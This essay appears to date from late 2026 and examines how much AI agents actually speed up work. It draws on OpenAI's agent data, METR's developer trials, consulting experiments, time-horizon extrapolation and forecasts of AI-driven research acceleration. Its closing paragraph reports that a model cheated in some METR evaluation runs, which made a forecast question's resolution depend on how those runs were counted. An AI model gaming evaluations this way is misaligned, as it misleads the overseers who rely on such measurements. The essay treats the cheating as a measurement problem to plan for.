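Agents can make people busier without helping them finish more. By October, agents at OpenAI were running each day for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, about 11 times as much as in May, but a long run may produce nothing useful. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

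He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that pull requests (submitted code changes) outside the AI companies had reached 2.09 times their baseline. This is a large increase, but the count does not measure what the changes are worth. Programmers can raise it by splitting one large change into two small ones, and a fix for hastily written code counts as much as a feature customers have been waiting for.

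Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Releases are closer to finished work than coding activity is, because a team normally publishes a new version only once it thinks the software is ready.

One explanation is that coding is only part of the work. Suppose it takes up a share *c* of the effort behind a release, AI makes it *s* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

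1 / ((1 − c) + c / s)

A 180 percent rise in coding activity corresponds to an *s* of 2.8. For releases to grow by a factor of 1.3, *c* must be about 0.36, so a team that spent a little over a third of its effort on coding would see roughly the pattern that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the same team would release only 56 percent more, because the planning, reviewing and testing would remain.

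This is an illustration, not a measurement of how programmers spend their time. The 180 percent is the top of a range, and a rise in coding activity is not the same as a rise in coding speed. Some of the extra code may be poor or belong to projects that nobody means to release. Agents could also add to the rest of the work by giving colleagues more changes to review, in which case releases would grow less than the formula predicts.

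OpenAI expects something similar in its own research. It predicts that as agents take over more tasks, those hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' time and limit the overall pace. In its September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. When researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released that month, they credited them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, those working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, said they developed some ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

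## How can a user judge whether to hand over a task?

OpenAI's researchers use agents every day and seem to have learned which requests are worth making. Most people have only a general impression of whether AI saves them time, and a careful test found such impressions badly wrong.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. The programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

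The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The programmers were fairly good at telling which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster than it was.

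AI slowed the programmers down most on the tasks they knew best, so the result doesn't rule out large time savings on unfamiliar code. The tools tested are also out of date. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that later models needed far less guidance, and that a slowdown had become much harder to believe. That may be right, but the trial showed that such impressions are unreliable.

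### Why the follow-up was hard to read

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

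Both new estimates suggest that AI saves programmers time, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

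Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to 12 minutes each. This reduces the total from 20 hours to 16.4, a saving of 18 percent. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks to a trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Working time had become hard to measure too, because some programmers did other things while an agent ran. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

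Surveys avoid these problems but record only what people believe. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The same people said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have shown. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

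### Two tasks that looked alike

A user's impression of which tasks suit AI can also be wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had GPT-4 while the rest worked without AI. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 smaller tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of these tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work that graders scored about 32 percent higher.

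The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that changed what the figures meant. Of those working without AI, 84.5 percent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those using GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also got a short introduction to using it well. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the introduction helped.

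How well an answer reads is a poor guide to whether it is right. Graders who did not know the right answer found the recommendations written with AI more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong. Wrong answers written with AI scored about one and a half points higher on a ten-point scale than wrong answers written without it.

The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, and confirmed this beforehand by testing it. The experiment shows that skilled people can follow AI to a wrong answer in their own field, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Newer models may well solve this task, but their success still varies widely between kinds of work, as OpenAI's records of its own agents showed.

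The gain from AI also depends on the person. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants who scored below average on a first task improved by 31 percent with GPT-4, and the rest by 11 percent. Part of that gap would appear even without AI, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. Still, a colleague's enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much a user with different skills would gain.

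### Counting the hours

A user can replace the general question of whether AI is good enough with a comparison of costs. Handing over a task pays if the time to brief the system, the time to check the result and the expected cost of failures add up to less than doing the work oneself:

B + C + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × D + m × L] < D

Here *B* is the briefing time, *C* the checking time and *D* the time the user would need to do the task. The system succeeds with probability *p*, the user misses a share *m* of its failures, and each missed failure causes a loss *L*. A failure the user catches adds *D*, because the user then does the task from scratch.

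An eight-hour task might need half an hour of briefing and an hour of checking, with a success rate of 35 percent, which is what OpenAI's agents achieved on tasks of four to eight hours. If the user catches every failure and redoes the work by hand, the expected time is 0.5 + 1 + 0.65 × 8, or 6.7 hours, so handing over the task saves 1.3 hours. If the user misses one failure in five, and each missed failure takes 20 hours to fix, the expected time rises to 8.3 hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

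In this example, a system that fails nearly two times in three can still save time, but only if the user catches more than five in six of its failures. If the user catches every failure, the system saves time whenever its success rate is above 19 percent. That threshold would rise to 81 percent if checking took six hours instead of one. A user can't decide from a model's 50% or 80% time horizon alone, because the success rate they need depends on how hard the work is to check.

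People make mistakes too. If the user would get the same task wrong one time in 20 without noticing, and again lost 20 hours each time, doing it by hand would take nine hours on average. Handing it over would take 8.8 hours on average, including the time lost to missed failures, so it becomes the slightly better choice.

The share of failures a user misses is the hardest of these numbers to know, but a second check of some accepted work gives an estimate. Suppose a user rejects eight of 40 results, and a colleague who closely checks the 32 accepted results finds two more failures. The user has then missed two of the ten failures.

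Users may also count only their own hours and leave out the time other people spend checking the work, which can make using AI look more successful than it is. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from the company Faros AI that cover 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

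The rule also assumes that the task is worth doing. If nobody would have built the dashboard by hand, handing it over does not save the eight hours that would have taken, and the user should instead compare the time and money spent on handing it over with what the dashboard is worth.

### A trial of one's own

The success rate in the rule has to come from the user's own kind of work. A simple way to estimate it is to take 20 recent tasks from a calendar or work log and give them to the system as if they were new, after removing the finished versions from any files it can read. Choosing tasks from memory favours striking successes and failures, and choosing them after seeing some results makes it easy to leave out awkward cases.

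Before looking at any results, the user should write down what would make one acceptable. In *KOLAB*, a study of professionals working with AI agents (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote criteria for each step of their work. One architect gave an agent's design brief four out of five, although it failed one of her four criteria, which was to give a clear architectural reason for each improvement. An overall score can hide a missing requirement, and it is easier to decide whether that requirement matters before seeing a well-presented document.

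Where possible, someone else should mark the system's results alongside the user's own versions, without knowing which is which. This also shows how often the user's work would fail the same standard. For some tasks, only the user knows enough to judge the result, so blind marking is impractical, but a written standard still limits how far the user can adjust the marks afterwards.

To test whether AI saves time, a user can list the coming weeks' tasks, estimate how long each will take, and flip a coin to decide which ones to do with AI. Mike Judge, a programmer who had read about METR's trial, did this for six weeks and found that AI slowed him down by 21 percent, according to AI But Easy's *AI made these developers slower*.

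One person's task times are very noisy, though. If about two-thirds of someone's tasks take between half and twice the typical time, chance alone could produce a difference of about 40 percent between the groups, even with 30 tasks in each. Dividing each actual time by the estimate made beforehand removes some of the noise. Becker and colleagues used their programmers' forecasts for a similar purpose.

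Model updates can change what the system does well, so they are a reason to repeat the test. Reusing the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, but a user who has spent months adjusting instructions to suit those 20 tasks should add some new ones.

### What 20 or 30 tasks can show

If a system succeeds at seven of 20 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 59 percent. In the eight-hour example, where the user misses one failure in five, the system needs a success rate of at least 37.5 percent, so the test can't show whether the system is good enough. Fourteen successes would be enough, because the plausible range would then start at 46 percent. A small test is therefore conclusive only when the system's success rate is far from the required one.

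A long run of successes also proves less than it seems to. If a system fails with probability *f*, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − f)³⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

so 30 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 10 percent. As a rule of thumb, *n* successes without a failure leave room for a failure rate of about 3/*n*, and ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes about 300.

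Whether 30 successes are enough to stop checking depends on how much time a missed failure wastes. In the example, catching a failure replaces a 20-hour loss with eight hours of rework, which saves 12 hours. Since the user catches four failures in five, checking saves an average of 9.6 hours per failure. An hour of checking per task therefore saves time overall if more than about one task in ten fails, and 30 successes are just enough to make that unlikely. If a missed failure wasted 200 hours, checking would save time even if only about one task in 154 failed, and the user would need about 460 successes in a row before stopping.

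All these figures apply only if the next task resembles the earlier ones. Thirty correct summaries of standard leases are little evidence of how well the system will summarize a lease with unusual terms, and an update to the model may make the old record irrelevant.

### Dividing a day's work

For a non-routine task that takes a day or more, the user can often avoid an all-or-nothing decision. Suppose a charity wants to know why its volunteers leave. Handing over that question in one piece would produce a report that is hard to check. The charity's manager could instead divide the work so that most parts end in something she can test:

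| Part of the work | Who does it | How the manager checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the board needs to know | Manager | She asks the chair |
| Clean up three years of volunteer records | Agent | She compares the totals with the annual reports |
| Count departures by branch and length of service | Agent | She recounts two branches |
| Sort the comments on exit forms by theme | Agent | She sorts 30 of them herself before looking |
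| Draft possible explanations, with the evidence against each | Agent | She traces every claim to a count or a comment |
| Recommend what to change | Manager | There is no quick check |

Suppose the agent's four parts would take her two hours each, and the agent succeeds at each one 77 percent of the time. Its chance of getting all four right is 0.77⁴, or about 35 percent, as in the eight-hour example. Even if briefing and checking take twice as long as before, three hours in all, her expected time is 3 + 4 × 0.23 × 2, or 4.8 hours, compared with 6.7 for the undivided task. Each failure now means two hours of rework instead of eight. The agent may also do better, since it starts each part from work she has already corrected.

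Most of this advantage depends on catching the failures. If she still misses one in five failures and each miss adds 20 hours, the expected time is 8.2 hours, hardly better than before. If the smaller parts are easier to check and she misses only one in ten, it falls to 6.5 hours.

Hayati and colleagues recorded professionals working with agents in this step-by-step way. Fifty people from 40 occupations each brought real problems from their jobs to two sessions, which lasted a little over an hour on average and usually had about five steps. They worked mainly with Claude. Of the 692 agent outputs the researchers tracked, the professionals used 66 percent unchanged, edited 19 percent and rejected 15 percent. An average session therefore had two or three outputs that would have caused trouble, or at least disappointed someone, if used unchanged.

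The outputs participants used weren't necessarily correct, and the researchers had encouraged participants to involve the agent often. The sessions were also much shorter than a working day. Still, they show how much people's habits differ by field. In legal work, people changed 41 percent of the outputs before using them, about twice the share in any other field.

A sound designer working on a property video found Claude more useful when he asked for smaller things, such as a particular sound effect. He had first asked it to analyse the whole video, which took almost 20 minutes, and then a fragment, which took another ten. By then he had finished most of the work he had kept for himself.

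Sessions in which people did other work while the agent was running tended to get slightly lower satisfaction ratings. Switching between tasks may have been a burden, but some people may have started other work because the agent was already slow or unhelpful.

Users can't yet rely on an AI model to predict which parts will need their attention. When given recordings that stopped before the professional reacted to an output, Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that professionals would use 71 percent of the outputs they went on to reject.

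Dividing a task also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. The manager has to decide what the parts are, which is much of what made the task non-routine, so the agent does less of the difficult thinking. Her plan also limits what the agent can find. If volunteers are leaving because a bus route closed, an agent that only counts departures by branch and length of service may never look at a map, but one given the whole question might. The report can therefore miss the reason even if every part passes its check. When a wrong answer would be easy to discard, she could give a second agent the undivided question and see whether it finds anything her plan left out.

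## How should a forecaster use these comparisons?

A user can try a system on 20 tasks before relying on it. A forecaster has to judge systems that do not exist yet, and many forecasts of expert-level AI do so by extending METR's trend. The calculation is short:

months until the target = d × log₂(H / h)

Here *h* is the best current time horizon, *H* is the horizon the work requires, and *d* is the doubling time in months. If the best horizon is 40 hours, the work requires 160 hours, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the wait is two doublings, or 7.2 months.

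The result assumes that horizons keep doubling at the same rate, that METR's tasks resemble the work, that the success rate used to define the horizon is high enough, and that the forecaster knows what *H* is.

### Will the trend continue?

Things that double early in their growth rarely keep doubling for long. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, gave a specific reason to expect a slowdown. Developers had recently been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly, which was possible because it started as a small part of a model's cost. Once it became a large part, this spending could no longer grow so fast, and the doubling time for time horizons would probably return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

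That had not happened by November, when the reported doubling time was still 3.6 months. The argument could still prove right in 2027, and a return to a seven-month doubling time would nearly double the wait for any target. The trend could also speed up if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

### Do the tasks resemble the work?

The 2025 paper that introduced time horizons predicted that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if its results carried over to real work. Second Thoughts points out that the prediction depends heavily on that condition. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 on its 16-point messiness scale and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

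Supporters of the extrapolation can reply that shorter time horizons in a field need not mean slower growth. METR found in 2025 that horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming but grew at a similar rate. If both doubled every 3.6 months, computer use would be 19 to 24 months behind programming. But Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, so a forecaster cannot assume that every field follows programming after a fixed delay.

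METR's results give no growth rate for work that depends on judgement, such as designing AI evaluations. A date calculated from METR's trend therefore applies to software work with checkable results, and forecasters need separate evidence to apply it to law or management.

### Is success half the time enough?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to the alarm after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. He objected that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 percent. METR's task suite seemed too easy to measure Mythos Preview at 50 percent success, but it was still more than hard enough at 80 percent.

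The usual reply to Marcus is that people can use an unreliable system if they can easily check its work, as OpenAI's researchers do. That reply holds for some work, but not for work that nobody will check or where one failure does serious harm.

His objection can be expressed as a delay. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon, so at 3.6 months per doubling, a forecaster who needs 80% success should add about a year to the date for 50% success. For 99% success, the logistic curve fitted to the same results gives a delay of 41 months, and an exponential curve gives 22. We can't tell from METR's data which curve is right at that level, and this alone makes a forecast of near-perfect reliability uncertain by at least a year and a half.

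These delays also hold only if horizons grow equally fast at every success rate. In early 2026, readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that 80% horizons had recently grown more slowly than 50% horizons. The error that METR corrected in March caused part of the difference, but OpenAI's workplace data show a similar pattern unless many of the requests were impossible.

Marcus also expected Mythos Preview to complete less than 20 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. He was probably right, since the later Claude Fable 5 completed only 15.8 percent in July. Four months later, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent. His warning about reliability was sound, but July's low score was a poor guide to results at the end of the year.

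### How long a horizon does a job require?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has tried to predict the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought this would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He assumed that the horizon doubles every four months, so that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

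By August the group had become less confident that horizons could answer the question. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They came to prefer a forecast based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

Cotra suggests that the required horizon might be fairly short because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but a month-long project usually divides well, and a project that takes years of work almost always has to be divided. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take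 two months.

Starting from 40 hours, a requirement of 80 hours is 3.6 months away, one working year (about 2,000 hours) is 20 months away, and three working years are 26 months away. Informed people have considered all three requirements plausible. Most of these people also have a success rate above 50 percent in mind, which would push every date back.

### One target, two starting points

A forecast can depend as much on the starting point as on the target. One possible target is a 50% horizon of 160 hours, about a month of one person's work. The best horizon on benchmarks in November 2026 was about 40 hours. Faisal reports about a working week for recent models, and Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, though neither figure is a precise measurement.

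A reasonable starting point for real workplaces is a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours. OpenAI's October success rates imply a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes if all its researchers' requests were possible, and 3 hours if a tenth were impossible. The benchmark horizon is 16 times as long, a difference of four doublings.

| Starting horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | 160 hours reached |
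|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (benchmark) | 3.6 months | 2 | June 2027 |
| 40 hours (benchmark) | 7 months | 2 | January 2028 |
| 2.5 hours (workplace) | 3.6 months | 6 | September 2028 |
| 2.5 hours (workplace) | 5 months | 6 | May 2029 |
| 2.5 hours (workplace) | 7 months | 6 | May 2030 |

If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the workplace date comes a little over 14 months after the benchmark date. If both double every seven months, it comes 28 months after. The gap is nearly two years if benchmark horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months but workplace horizons double only every five months. OpenAI's March and October rates suggest that five-month figure when no requests are treated as impossible. However, two measurements from one company are weak evidence for any growth rate, especially since its users changed what they asked for between the two.

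An error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the workplace horizon were five hours, every workplace date would be one doubling time earlier. Each extra month in the doubling time adds six months to the wait if the starting horizon is 2.5 hours, compared with two months if it is 40 hours. A few more quarters of comparable workplace data would therefore improve the forecast more than a better estimate of today's benchmark horizon.

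The two calculations may also measure task length differently. METR counts newcomers' hours, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to people who already know the code. If so, the 160 hours in the lower rows are a month of an insider's work, which could take a newcomer most of a year or longer. Both sets of dates could then be right, with June 2027 applying to month-long tasks of METR's kind and the later dates to a month of an experienced employee's own work. It is a mistake to treat a date derived from the benchmark horizon as a date for the employee's job.

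### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence that the trend might speed up is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, examined the scores of unreleased models and held about 15 interviews. In the passages thezvi quotes, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

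The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

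Some other analyses of the scores give smaller effects. Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the study, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses and was 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, says Toby Ord also gets about 1.4 by treating Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run.

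Rodriguez relays the reply that METR relied mainly on other evidence, but outsiders cannot check that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic thought the study was "missing too much" and that Cotra wanted far more concrete evidence. The public data make some acceleration likely, but readers have to trust METR's judgement to accept a figure near two.

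A forecaster should not halve the 3.6-month doubling time. That figure already covers models built during the faster period, so halving it would count part of the acceleration twice.

### Why faster progress is not parity

An AI system can double the pace of research without matching the researchers. Suppose coding and running experiments take 60 percent of a project's time, and choosing what to try takes the rest. If AI makes the first part six times as fast but can't do the second at all, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5 times as long as before.

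Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

The index also compares Anthropic's models with its earlier models, not with people. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index could also miss some gains. Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even as models have helped to solve famous problems.

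### How earlier forecasts have done

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon on software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. By March, Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that took people more than eight hours. She then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

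The November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of her January range and far below her March guess. The January forecast implied about a one-in-five chance of an outcome that high, so it was low but not badly wrong. The March revision looks like an overcorrection so far, although the 40 hours is a rounded figure from a new task suite and the year is not over.

A simple extrapolation did about as well. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons grow tenfold each year, which would have taken them from Opus 4.5's five hours to about 50 hours a year later. The analysis itself predicted that growth would slow.

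The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most of what its authors could measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to roughly 75 percent. At 75 percent, a year of progress in the scenario would take 16 months in reality.

The same group's forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would speed up research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November.

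The surprise brought their forecasts forward sharply. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their separate methods give these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

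| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's data on how much research it automates | Late 2027 |
| Extension of staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

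Most of these methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the newsletter thezvi, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

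Forecasts have missed in both directions, and respected forecasters have twice shifted their dates by a year or more in response to a single model or report. Giving only one date hides this instability. A forecaster could instead assign a probability to each row in the table of two starting points and update those probabilities as workplace data arrive.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

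A forecast is hard to score if people can't agree whether the event has happened. Anthropic ran into this problem with one of its safety thresholds, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez recounts that the company's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while METR got 1.97 from the private data. The index's confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

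In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's latest filing for its stock-market launch says it has now crossed that threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models. A threshold that specified the index, the comparison period, the models included and who does the calculation would have been less open to dispute.

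"Will AI match expert programmers by the end of 2027?" has the same weakness. A version that could be settled might ask whether any AI agent on general sale on 1 October 2027 will pass the following test by 31 December:

| Part of the question | Wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 50 issues drawn at random from those closed between July and September 2027 in ten named software projects, with the published fixes hidden | Using tasks the model saw in training, or a suite that its owner replaces before the deadline |
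| Human comparison | Each issue took a maintainer 8 to 40 logged hours | Confusing newcomers' hours with insiders' |
| Success rate | Acceptable work on at least 40 of the 50, with one attempt each and no human help | Counting only the best of many attempts |
| Budget | At most $500 per issue, including computing power | A success that costs more than hiring someone |
| Judge | Two of three maintainers would merge the code, without knowing who wrote it | Code that passes automatic tests but that a project would reject |

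Chance still affects whether an agent reaches 40 successes. An agent with a true success rate of 80 percent would do so 58 percent of the time. An agent at 70 percent would do so 8 percent of the time, and one at 90 percent almost always would. A forecaster who is sure the best agent will be at 80 percent should therefore answer 58 percent, not 100.

This question asks how reliably the agent can do insiders' work. To test for parity with human programmers, the question writer could hire some to work on the same 50 issues, with the same brief and budget, and require the agent to get at least as many fixes accepted as they do.

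The rules also have to specify, before anyone sees the results, how to count runs in which a model cheats. A question based on Cotra's median, asking whether any model would exceed 24 hours by the end of June 2026, could have resolved either way on GPT-5.6 Sol alone, depending on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.
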